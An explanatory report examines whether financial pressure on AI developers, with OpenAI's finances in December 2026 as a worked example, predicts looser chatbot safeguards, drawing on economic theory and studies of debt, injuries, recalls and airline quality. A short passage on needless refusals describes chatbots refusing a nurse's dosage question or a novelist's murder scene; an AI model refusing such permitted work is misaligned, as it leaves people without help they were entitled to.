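# Does financial pressure on AI developers predict looser behavioural safeguards in their products?

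## What counts as financial pressure, and what counts as a looser safeguard?

Companies that sell AI chatbots limit what those products will say and do. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a weapon, or refer a user who mentions suicide to a helpline. These limits are behavioural safeguards, a term that also covers the filters, age checks and staff behind them. Safeguards cost money to build and maintain, and some annoy paying customers. Many of these companies spend far more than they earn and rely on investors for the difference. They might therefore loosen their safeguards when they run short of money, miss a revenue target or lose investors' confidence. The answer to whether they have done so at those times depends a good deal on how "pressure" and "looser" are defined, because broad enough definitions will produce a link almost everywhere.

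### Three kinds of financial pressure

Financial pressure takes in three conditions, and a company can be in one of them without being in the others.

Funding stress means a company may run out of cash or cannot raise more on acceptable terms. The usual measure is runway, which is the company's cash divided by its burn (the cash it loses per month or year). A start-up with $12 million and a burn of $1 million a month has a runway of one year. Listed companies publish their cash and debts in regular filings, along with any doubt their managers have about surviving the next twelve months. When Anthropic, the maker of Claude, listed its shares in November 2026, it disclosed third-quarter revenue of about $17bn, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Private companies publish much less. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which is still private, the public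 has to rely mostly on leaks to reporters.

A company is under target pressure when it has cash but is missing, or fears missing, its goals for revenue, users or usage. Since those goals are mostly internal, the best evidence is often a leaked memo or investor presentation. The choice of goal matters as well as the size of the miss, because a product manager with a target for user numbers might well want different changes to a chatbot than one with a target for this quarter's revenue. In early December 2026, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the number of users would no longer be the company's most important measure until it went public. According to 虎嗅网, the new measure was "time-discounted revenue", which in practice means employees should prioritise whatever brings in more revenue soon.

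Investor sentiment is investors' willingness to fund a company. For a listed company, the share price gives a daily measure of it. For a private company, the signs are the size and valuation of its funding rounds, how long they take to close, and sometimes its suppliers' share prices. Sentiment can weaken for reasons that have little to do with the company. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) attributes OpenAI's difficulties partly to an industry-wide downturn, and the downturn to worries about AI spending and about a regulatory crackdown after the American midterm elections.

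### A worked example: OpenAI in early December 2026

OpenAI's position in the first days of December 2026 shows how far apart the three conditions can be.

The evidence of target pressure comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 3 December, which Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Unnamed sources told the Journal that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of roughly $50bn, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal plan. That shortfall implies a plan of about $62bn. The sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the company's newest model. In a Korean account of the same report, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, 박 (2026) adds that individuals and businesses had both raised their spending by less than OpenAI expected.

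Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and it can differ widely from the revenue a company books. OpenAI's actual revenue in the third quarter was $10bn, which annualises to $40bn, but its forecast for the whole of 2026 is $35bn. Forlini notes that companies may scale up a quarter, a month or a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its own method. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, the company adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage. The choice of period can matter a lot. OpenAI's finance chief put annualised advertising revenue at $3bn, but 虎嗅网 points out that this figure scales up revenue from Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days in the US. An annual rate of $3bn equals about $8 million for that day.

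In October, a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20bn below earlier estimates helped push the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, down 1.25% in a day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026). So the $50bn level is less reliable than the lack of growth, at least if OpenAI calculated the September and November figures in the same way.

Investor sentiment was weak too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI sought in September to raise $30bn at a valuation above $1.4tn, then cut this to $20bn at $1.25tn when demand disappointed. By 6 November it had raised only about $11bn, and it gave investors more time. Two investors told the newspaper that OpenAI might have to go public below $1.25tn unless the mood improved quickly (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Suppliers' securities are a rougher measure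 of sentiment about OpenAI. The price of insurance against a default by Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, reached a record on 4 December amid worry about OpenAI's finances. Nvidia, which makes the chips, fell 8% the same day, but its chief executive had just had a bruising Senate hearing, so that fall is weaker evidence of concern about OpenAI.

What about funding stress? The burn figure goes back to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which drew on people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI had forecast a burn of $25bn for 2026 as recently as February, and in 2025 it had burned $8bn, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. The cash figure has two sources that agree. Someone familiar with the finances told Forlini that OpenAI had $130bn on its balance sheet, and in 박's account the company itself puts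 its cash at the end of September above that amount. The runway is then

$130bn ÷ $45bn per year ≈ 2.9 years.

The estimate varies with the inputs, but in each case OpenAI has enough cash for more than two years. It burned only $3.7bn in the first quarter, so a total of $45bn for the year leaves about $41bn for the other nine months, or $55bn at a yearly rate. At that rate the money lasts a little under two and a half years. If OpenAI keeps to the $40bn it expects to burn in 2027, the money lasts more than three years. 杨 gives a less precise figure of "over $100bn" in cash, which would last at least two years and two months at $45bn a year. In December 2026 OpenAI was missing its targets and struggling to win over investors, but it was not close to running out of cash.

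However, OpenAI has committed to spend about $750bn on computing power up to the end of the decade, according to the Wall Street Journal. It plans to spend even more. A July presentation put the total for computing at $856bn, up from the $600bn it gave investors in February, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports from the Financial Times. The same presentation forecast revenue of about $840bn from 2026 to 2030, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. That is less than the planned spending on computing alone. OpenAI expected to burn $278bn over those five years, more than twice the cash it now holds, and the forecast assumes that revenue grows almost tenfold. If revenue were 20% lower throughout and spending stayed the same, the gap would widen by $168bn.

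OpenAI must therefore raise much more money or cut its plans, and borrowing is expensive because the major credit agencies have not rated it. If sentiment stayed weak into 2028, the company could come under funding stress. That had not happened by December 2026, so a study that recorded OpenAI as "short of money" in that month would be mislabelling weak sentiment as funding stress.

### Where a safeguard can loosen

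Loosening is a change, with a known date, that lets a product do more of what its safeguards had limited. Tightening is the reverse, and either can happen at any of six layers. The examples in the table are invented.

| Layer | What it is | An invented loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The rules a company sets for its product and its users | A company deletes the ban on romantic role-play from its rules. |
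| Training | The process that shapes how a model tends to respond, along with the standing instructions it receives before each conversation | Engineers reward the replies that users like best, and the model stops correcting users' mistakes about their medicines. |
| Filters | Separate software that checks messages and blocks some of them | An engineer raises the risk score at which the self-harm filter blocks a reply from 0.5 to 0.8. |
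| Age checks | Any method of telling children from adults | A company replaces its identity check with a box to tick. |
| Safety staffing | The people who test the product, review complaints and maintain the other layers | A company cuts its abuse-review team from thirty people to eight. |
| Decision to release | The judgement that a product is ready for the public | Managers launch a voice feature on schedule although the testers asked for three more weeks. |

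Only the first of these changes has to appear in the published policy. The company's rules against replies that encourage self-harm stay the same after the engineer raises the filter's threshold, so comparing the policy before and after would not reveal the change. Suppose that in a given week the filter gives 400 draft replies a score of 0.5 or more, and 120 of those a score of 0.8 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would let through 280 replies that the filter would previously have blocked.

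Conversely, a company may rewrite its policy to describe what its model already does, which changes the text but not the product. A history of AI safeguards that relies on published rules will miss some loosenings and count others that never happened, which is why testing the products themselves is so important when comparing companies.

Some changes are also hard to date. A policy usually carries a date, but a change in training or staffing may become public only months later, through a lawsuit or a former employee, and its effects may be delayed. The company that cut its review team to eight people might see no difference in the product until the backlog of complaints had grown. Layers can also change in opposite directions at once, as when a company permits sexual content for adults and introduces a stricter age check on the same day. Whether that counts as looser overall depends on how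 well the age check works, and it is better to record both changes than to combine them into one verdict.

### Needless refusals

Some safeguards protect hardly anyone, such as a chatbot's refusal to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller or to help a novelist with a murder scene. When a company removes such a refusal, the change is a loosening by the definition above because the product does more than before, but it adds little or no risk and most users would welcome it.

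The distinction matters because refusals of this kind also lose customers, so any company has a commercial reason to remove them, whether or not it is short of revenue. If an analyst counts every relaxation as a lapse, a company under financial pressure that merely fixed an irritating product will look reckless.

Many changes both remove excessive caution and weaken useful protection. A filter relaxed to allow the nurse's question may also allow the same question from someone planning an overdose. To classify such a change, it helps to know whether the company tested for harm beforehand, whether it replaced the broad safeguard with a narrower one, and whether harmful replies became more common afterwards. Companies' own descriptions are weak evidence, since a company that had weakened a useful safeguard would also have reason to call it excessive.

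### Predicting and causing

Financial pressure predicts looser safeguards if companies loosen them more often after periods of pressure than after periods without it. AI companies change their products constantly, so some loosening will follow almost any bad quarter. A list of such cases is therefore not evidence that pressure predicts loosening unless it is compared with how often loosening follows good quarters.

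Suppose, for example, that researchers follow ten companies for twenty quarters each, for a total of 200 company-quarters. The company was under pressure in 50 of these, and 15 of those 50 (30%) were followed within six months by a loosening that added risk. The same was true of 20 of the other 150 (about 13%). In this example, pressure predicts loosening fairly strongly.

Pressure might still cause none of the loosening. It is a cause only if the same company, in the same quarter, would have been less likely to loosen its safeguards without it. Suppose a rival launched a popular and more permissive chatbot in 60 of the 200 quarters. The launch took customers away, so 40 of those 60 were quarters of pressure. It also showed managers that the public wanted a more permissive product, and companies loosened their safeguards in 35% of those quarters, whether or not their own revenue had suffered.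 That is 14 of the 40 quarters with pressure and 7 of the 20 without. In quarters without a launch, the rate was 10% with or without pressure, or 1 in 10 and 13 in 130. These numbers add up to the totals above, 15 out of 50 and 20 out of 150, even though pressure made no difference. The rival's launch is a confounder, a third factor that produced both the pressure and the loosening.

The order of events can also mislead. A chatbot's weak safeguards may cause a scandal that drives off advertisers, in which case the loosening caused the financial pressure. Or managers may expect a bad quarter and loosen its safeguards before the press reports the figures, so that the pressure appears to come second when it came first. Public dates for both events are often too imprecise to show which happened.

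Prediction is enough for some purposes. A regulator who knew only that risky changes tend to follow missed targets could inspect companies more closely after a miss, without knowing why the changes happen. But a rule that made AI companies hold two years' cash in reserve would protect users only if a shortage of cash was the reason companies had loosened their safeguards.

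## Why would money trouble change how a product behaves?

If a shortage of cash loosens a chatbot's safeguards, some mechanism must connect the two. Economists and organisation researchers have proposed several, most of them decades before companies began selling today's AI chatbots. Some of their theories predict that a company in trouble will take less care, while others predict that it will take as much care as before, or more.

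### Reasons to take less care

A safeguard usually costs money now and pays off later, once users, parents and business customers have learned that the product is reliable. A company that may close in six months might never see that benefit, and a heavily indebted one may lose much of it to lenders. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed in a model that debt can make it harder for a company to promise high quality credibly. Something similar seems to happen in supermarkets, where *Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) found that heavily indebted firms ran out of stock more often.

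Maksimovic and Titman also found an exception. Debt can make a company's promise of quality more credible if its assets would sell for a good price in liquidation. A plausible reason is that the owners of a debt-free company could let quality slip, keep the savings and then sell the assets for themselves, whereas in an indebted company the lenders would take the proceeds. This exception might apply to an AI company that owns data centres, but probably not to one that rents its computing power and owns little besides a model and a brand.

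Debt can also make owners reckless. The economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody lends $100m to a firm whose owner has put in only $10,000. They answered that such an owner would favour long shots, because the owner would keep most of the gains while the lenders would bear most of the losses.

Suppose a chatbot company owes $100m. If it leaves its product alone, it will be worth $105m when the debt falls due, and the owners will keep $5m. If it launches a much more permissive product, there is a 20% chance that it will be worth $200m and an 80% chance that a scandal will leave it worth $50m. The launch cuts the company's expected value from $105m to $80m, but it raises the owners' expected share from $5m to $20m, because they now have a 20% chance of keeping $100m. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $100m to $60m. On average, the owners gain $15m even though the company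 loses $25m in value, because the lenders lose $40m.

If the debt were only $20m, the same owners would keep $85m by leaving the product alone and an average of $60m by launching, so they would refuse the gamble. Owners are tempted to gamble when they have little left to lose and someone else must be repaid before them. Lenders are repaid first, and so are many venture investors, whose shares often entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything.

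A company may also neglect safety because it could never pay for the harm it might do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident and owes $100,000. That person can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to prevent the accident than if it had cost that much. In a simplified version of Shavell's model, where c is spending on care, p(c) the chance of an accident, L the harm and A the company's assets, society would want the company to minimise

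c + p(c) × L,

but a company with assets smaller than L minimises

c + p(c) × A.

Suppose an age check costs $5m and cuts the chance of a $100m judgment from 20% to 10%. It prevents $10m of expected harm, so it is worth having. But a company with only $30m in assets can't lose more than that, so the check would save it only $3m, and the company won't install it.

That example assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care the law requires owes nothing. If the age check meets that standard, installing it removes the whole 20% chance of losing $30m. That is an expected loss of $6m, so the check is now worth its $5m cost. Shavell concludes that companies with low enough assets take too little care under both rules, but that the problem is less severe under negligence.

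*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a complication raised by the economist Randolph Beard. When precautions cost money, a nearly insolvent company pays for them partly with money that its victims would otherwise have received, so they cost the company less than they appear to. This effect matters less when the harm is rarer. A company with OpenAI's $130bn could cover almost any judgment that a single family might win, so Shavell's argument applies to OpenAI mainly for disasters. It applies much more readily to a small company that sells companion chatbots.

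The argument so far includes only the loss of a company's current assets. When a company becomes insolvent, its owners also lose its future profits, which gives them a motive to keep it in business. Trout, who works for an AI insurance underwriter, describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric of how that motive affects the care a company takes. In the model, a company can fail because it has to pay damages or because its profits are poor. If damages are the greater danger, it may take even more care than a company with no money worries. If poor profits are the greater danger, every dollar it spends on safety makes failure more likely, so it takes less care than Shavell's argument alone would predict.

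Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, which harms people outside the company. Trout objects to extending the result to a company's own customers, because a safer product may be a better one that sells more. This is true of some chatbot safeguards, such as a filter that stops a customer-service bot from insulting shoppers. But a rule that ends a lonely user's conversation after three hours reduces usage. Evans and Gilpatric also assume that profits cluster around one likely level. But a company that has staked its future on a single launch will either succeed or fail, and its level of care may rise and fall as its assets grow.

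None of this explains very well why a company with plenty of cash would loosen its safeguards after missing a target. Staff incentives may explain more. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when employees divide their effort between a task that is easy to measure and one that is not, a strong reward for the first draws effort away from the second. A company can easily count its daily users, but it may have no count of the teenagers who have become dependent on its chatbot. If executives react to a missed target by tying more pay and promotion to user numbers, the product team will have less time for those teenagers, even though nobody has told it to neglect them. OpenAI's December 2026 memo changed staff incentives in this way by making near-term revenue the main measure of success, but that does not show whether any safeguard changed as a result.

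In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) describe how safety standards can loosen without anyone weighing the pros and cons. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had recorded erosion in the seals of its booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next approval easier. The launch had been delayed several times, and by the night before the disaster, engineers who wanted another delay had to prove that launching was unsafe, whereas earlier its supporters would have had to prove that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues argue that competition has shifted the burden of proof in the same way at AI companies. However, their evidence for the mechanism comes from three famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same pressures don't lead to disaster.

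### Reasons to take as much care, or more

A company in danger may stick to what it knows. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) draws on earlier research to argue that organisations under threat take in less information, concentrate control at the top and fall back on well-learned responses. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting staff, define a threat as a situation in which people expect harm to their organisation's vital interests. A chatbot company running out of cash would surely qualify. If it reacted rigidly, it would be less likely to try a feature it had never offered, such as a sexual role-play mode.

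But rigidity preserves bad habits as well as good ones. If a company is used to releasing products quickly and repairing them afterwards, falling back on routine means continuing to do that. Tighter control at the top could also leave the safety team without a say, and a narrower flow of information could keep users' complaints from reaching the people in charge. The theory therefore predicts that existing habits will persist, more than that companies will become cautious. It is also hard to apply to a particular company, because *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) still lists which threats produce rigidity, and under what conditions, among the questions left open after four decades of research.

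Outside funders may be a stronger restraint. A company that needs money has to please those who can provide it, and some of them may insist on safeguards. Lenders, for instance, can write conditions into a loan. Jensen and Meckling doubted that such conditions could ever protect lenders completely, because they would have to cover most of what the company does. A bank seems unlikely to set details such as the score at which a self-harm filter blocks a reply.

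Lenders also need a reason to care how a firm behaves. In 2008, an American court ruling involving Apex Oil made it harder for bankrupt firms to escape the cost of cleaning up certain pollutants, which left less money for their creditors. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* that the ruling gave creditors of firms near bankruptcy a financial reason to press for lower emissions. In Van Tassel's model, in *Debt structure and environmental compliance*, lenders' oversight adds to the regulator's only if public enforcement is already strong enough, and larger amounts of pollution require stronger enforcement. If the same holds for AI, lenders will take little interest in a chatbot's behaviour unless courts or regulators can make harmful replies expensive.

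Customers can apply pressure too. Jensen and Meckling observed that people who buy computers depend on the manufacturer for maintenance and new software, so they are less willing to buy from one that might go bankrupt. A business that builds its customer service on a chatbot depends on the developer in much the same way, and it also has to worry that the chatbot will embarrass it. Advertisers may not want their brands next to sexual or violent conversations. A company that plans to sell shares to the public has to persuade future shareholders that lawsuits will not use up its profits. Some of OpenAI's investors objected to its plans for adult content.

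The effect of financial pressure on a product depends partly on whose money the company needs. An investor who fears that growth has stalled may push for a feature that a bank or an advertiser would veto. Managers' interests can also differ from owners'. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers who expect to lose their jobs in a bankruptcy have reason to avoid risks that shareholders would welcome.

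### A small model

A simple formula shows how these forces can pull against each other. Suppose a company loosens a safeguard if

g > s × p × min(L, A).

Here g is the gain from loosening safeguards, s is the chance that the company survives long enough to pay for any harm, and p is the chance that a court or regulator penalises the company. L is the penalty and A is the company's assets. The company cannot pay more than it has, so the most it can pay is min(L, A), the smaller of the two. In the invented cases below, g is $10m, p is 0.2 and L is $100m.

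| Company | Expected cost of loosening | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to survive (s = 0.9), with ample assets | 0.9 × 0.2 × $100m = $18m | Keep the safeguard |
| Unlikely to survive (s = 0.4), with ample assets for now | 0.4 × 0.2 × $100m = $8m | Loosen it |
| Unlikely to survive, with a 10% chance that loosening costs it $50m of funding | $8m + 0.1 × $50m = $13m | Keep the safeguard |
| Likely to survive, with assets of only $30m | 0.9 × 0.2 × $30m = $5.4m | Loosen it |

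The first two companies differ only in their chance of survival, and the choice changes when that chance drops below 50%. The third has the same chance of survival as the second but depends on a funder who might withdraw. Even a 4% chance of losing the $50m would make the third company indifferent.

The result also depends on when the funder would leave. The table assumes this would happen soon, while the company still exists, so the full $5m counts. If the funder would leave only after the company may have failed, the $5m counts as $2m (0.4 × $5m). The total cost is then $10m, and the company has no reason to prefer either choice.

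The table also leaves out the survival motive. If the third company's future profits are worth $200m provided it survives, and the revenue from loosening raises its chance of survival from 40% to 50%, the gain grows by $20m to $30m. The expected cost rises only to $15m, a $10m expected penalty plus the $5m of funding, so the company now loosens its safeguards. If the fourth company has the same future profits, a $100m penalty would bankrupt it and take both its $30m of assets and the $200m. Its expected cost rises from $5.4m to $41.4m, so it keeps the safeguard. Evans and Gilpatric found both results, the first when poor profits are the main danger and the second when damages are.

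Theory alone does not settle whether financial pressure loosens safeguards. The answer depends on things outsiders can rarely observe, such as the chance of punishment and how funders would react, and these probably vary between safeguards even within one company. It also depends on the kind of pressure. OpenAI had enough cash in December 2026 to last more than two years, so a low chance of survival would hardly explain a loosening there. Pressure would have to work through g, for example because managers valued extra revenue more before a share sale.

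The formula also excludes harm to users unless someone punishes the company for it, and it leaves out managers who would keep a safeguard because they think it is right.

### An experiment with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people choose when safety slows them down. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and whoever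 was ahead at the end won 100 points.

Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the game, but only for players who finished first or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds would face a 40% risk.

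Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and a separate measure of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Unsafe was more common in the 10% group, which they added later. They then searched the data for other patterns.

The clearest result was that players copied their rivals. When two players were about level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers also report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which they attribute to a fear of falling behind.

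That second finding is weaker than the study's title implies. It rests on 2,888 decisions by 338 players. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players whose own last move had been Unsafe, those further behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

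The rules may also have produced some of the effect. Since losers faced no setback, a player too far behind to catch up risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, much as a company about to close has little to fear from a fine in three years. The game is therefore a reasonable illustration of the model above, but weaker evidence about whether falling behind frightens people into carelessness.

The experiment has further limits as evidence about companies. No player was short of money, and being behind a rival is closer to pressure to meet a target than to funding stress. Every player had a rival, so the results cannot show how people would have chosen without one. Unlike a chatbot's failures, which hurt its users, the setback hurt only the player. The players also had no lenders, advertisers or business customers who could object, so the experiment left out most of the restraints that might lead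 a real company to keep its safeguards.

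## What do studies of indebted and cash-short companies find?

Researchers have tested these theories on factories, supermarkets, mines and airlines, where records exist of both a company's finances and the harm it does. Most have found that companies with heavy debts or little cash injure more workers or sell worse products. However, the effects are usually modest, and some researchers have found more harm at companies that were doing well.

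### Debt and injuries at work

American employers must log any injury that needs more than first aid. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched those logs with the accounts of the firms that owned the workplaces. Their sample contained 43,721 yearly records from 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 firms. Their main measure of financial pressure was leverage, a firm's debt as a share of its assets.

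A 22-percentage-point increase in leverage (one standard deviation in the sample) was associated with a 5.6% higher injury rate the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day or more rose by 6.5%. The average workplace recorded about 4.1 injuries a year for every 100 employees, so the 5.6% amounts to roughly one extra injury a year for every 430 employees. That is a small change, but larger than earlier estimates of the reduction in injuries from a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

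Indebted firms may differ from other firms in more than their debt. Heavy machinery is dangerous and also makes good collateral, so a firm that owns a lot of it may have both more injuries and bigger loans. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself in other years, which they could do for the 7,918 workplaces that appeared more than once. In this comparison, injuries were still linked to debt but no longer to cash balances or cash flow, although those links had looked strong across the whole sample.

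Cohn and Wardlaw also checked the order of events. Injuries were related to firms' debt in the previous two years but not to their debt in later years, which suggests that accidents were not draining firms' money and forcing them to borrow. Even so, they did not regard this part of their work as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that firms with more debt violated safety rules less often. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that it did not compare each firm with itself over time. They add that a firm can cut its safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking any rule. If they are right, a company's compliance record can improve while its workplaces get more dangerous. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company can relax a filter without any change to the company's published policy.

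### Using a windfall to separate cause from correlation

Outside events sometimes give money to some firms and not to others, for reasons unrelated to safety. Comparing injuries at the two groups approximates an experiment nobody can run, in which one of two identical firms receives cash at random. In 2004, Congress let American companies bring home their foreign profits at a one-off tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%, and they brought back $312bn. Companies without foreign profits gained nothing.

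Cohn and Wardlaw sorted workplaces by whether the parent company had earned foreign profits from 2001 to 2003. They paired each workplace that stood to benefit with one that did not but was similar in size, debts and other recorded features. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups between 2002–03 and 2005–06. The invented figures below, in injuries per 100 employees, show why they needed both groups.

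| Workplaces | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent received the windfall | 4.2 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| Parent did not | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.2 |

Injuries fell by 0.4 where there was a windfall and by 0.2 where there was none, perhaps because equipment was getting safer everywhere. The estimated effect of the money is therefore a fall of 0.2, half what a simple before-and-after comparison would give. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the windfall. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups were moving together beforehand. In the real data, the trends before 2004 were almost identical.

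The cash windfall that firms received reduced injuries by about 2.4% of the average rate. Cohn and Wardlaw's larger figure, 8.7%, is an extrapolation to a cash injection worth 14.6% of a firm's assets. The actual windfall was probably less than a third of that size.

The researchers repeated the test with two other shocks. When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, injuries rose at firms that happened to have a lot of debt falling due and could not easily refinance it. When oil prices climbed, injuries fell at the non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil. Scaled up in the same way, the effects were 11.9% for the credit freeze and 8.4% for oil prices, although the credit-freeze coefficient in the paper's text implies a figure closer to 9%. In the tax and oil tests, the effect was stronger at firms with more debt.

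Each test has a weakness. In the crisis test, the two groups came from different industries, and their injury rates had followed different trends before the crisis. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 firms. The tax result lost statistical significance in one version that paired workplaces within the same industry, but not in another. The best argument for the findings is that a firm's exposure to one shock was almost unrelated to its exposure to the other two. This makes the tests close to independent, so a hidden factor could explain the findings only if it biased all three tests in the same direction.

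### Recalls and empty shelves

A chatbot's safeguards protect customers more than staff, so studies of products are a closer comparison. They also bear on Trout's objection that a company has a commercial reason to look after its own customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher likelihood of distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. For better evidence of causation, they used two outside shocks that cut the cash flow of whole industries. They also found more product problems at firms with a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began.

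Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, because a recall requires both a defect and a decision to admit it. If firms short of cash put off expensive recalls, the true link between cash shortages and unsafe products is stronger than the measured one.

Matsa found that heavily indebted supermarket chains ran out of stock more often. Managers cannot hide shortages so easily, because the records behind the US consumer price index show when items were missing from the shelves. Matsa interprets the shortages as a sign that the chains were saving cash for their lenders at the risk of losing sales and customers' loyalty. Competitive pressure had the opposite effect. In *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, Matsa (2011) found that competition from Walmart cut shortages at large chains by about a third. A rival's arrival might not improve an AI company's self-harm filter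 in the same way, because parents cannot see how the filter is set, whereas shoppers notice an empty shelf and can go elsewhere.

Whether debt lowers product quality seems to depend on a firm's own funds and on how well creditors can enforce their debts. Bernini, Guillou and Bellone (2013) studied 6,229 French exporters and found that those with more debt sold lower-quality goods, but only where the firm's own funds were too small to cover its current expenses. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which compares China with the United States, reports more product failures at distressed companies where creditors can enforce their debts effectively. Where enforcement is weak, heavily indebted firms invested more and had fewer failures. Both results suggest that debt harms quality mainly by forcing firms to find cash by a certain date.

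### Airlines in distress and in bankruptcy

Airlines offer a way to test that idea, because many have gone bankrupt and kept flying. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) examined mishandled baggage, punctuality and fares, and corrected statistically for the possibility that bad service had caused the financial trouble. Service got worse when an airline was in financial distress but recovered in bankruptcy.

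Phillips and Sertsios explain this result by treating quality as a trade-off between cash today and revenue later, which bankruptcy alters. An airline in distress must still make all its debt payments. Spending on baggage handlers leaves it less cash for lenders next month, and it may not survive long enough for better service to bring in more revenue. In a US bankruptcy reorganisation, a court halts most debt collection while the company keeps trading, and new lenders can often get priority over old ones. The airline then has some cash to spend and a strong reason to reassure nervous passengers. On this account, customers are most at risk as a company approaches insolvency.

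Lenders can also gain power over a company before it is bankrupt. Most large loans come with covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of profits. When a firm breaks one, its lenders can demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe after such violations, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders pressed for. This is evidence against the hope that funders will restrain companies, at least where the funders bear little of the cost of injuries.

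*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found a pattern in accidents similar to the one in lost luggage, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue), so that the cost of a crash could not distort the profit figure. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

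The result was only marginally significant in its basic form. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run record, which is evidence against the idea that the result only reflects good managers delivering both profits and safety. Earlier researchers had found little connection, but their samples were much smaller and the event they studied is rare.

The link was fairly strong among the smaller carriers, and there was no clear link among the largest, but the accident data were too thin to prove that size made a difference. Rose also looked at incidents, meaning hazards that stopped short of an accident. At the smaller carriers, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incident reports. At the largest, reports rose slightly with profits, which may reflect reporting more than safety, since a careful airline may report more of its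 near misses. Rose also suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator watches them more closely. Both would be reasons to expect a weaker link at Google than at a start-up selling companion chatbots.

### Just reaching the target

The studies so far deal mostly with funding stress. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied target pressure, specifically the pressure to meet stock-market analysts' profit forecasts. Injuries were more common at firms that met the forecast exactly or just beat it than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The sample was 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 firms, according to the researchers' own summary, which MEC&F Expert Engineers (2017) reposted in *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*. According to OHS Insider's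 *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at the firms that met or just beat the forecast, against one in 27 at the others. With other factors held constant, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at the firms that met or just beat it.

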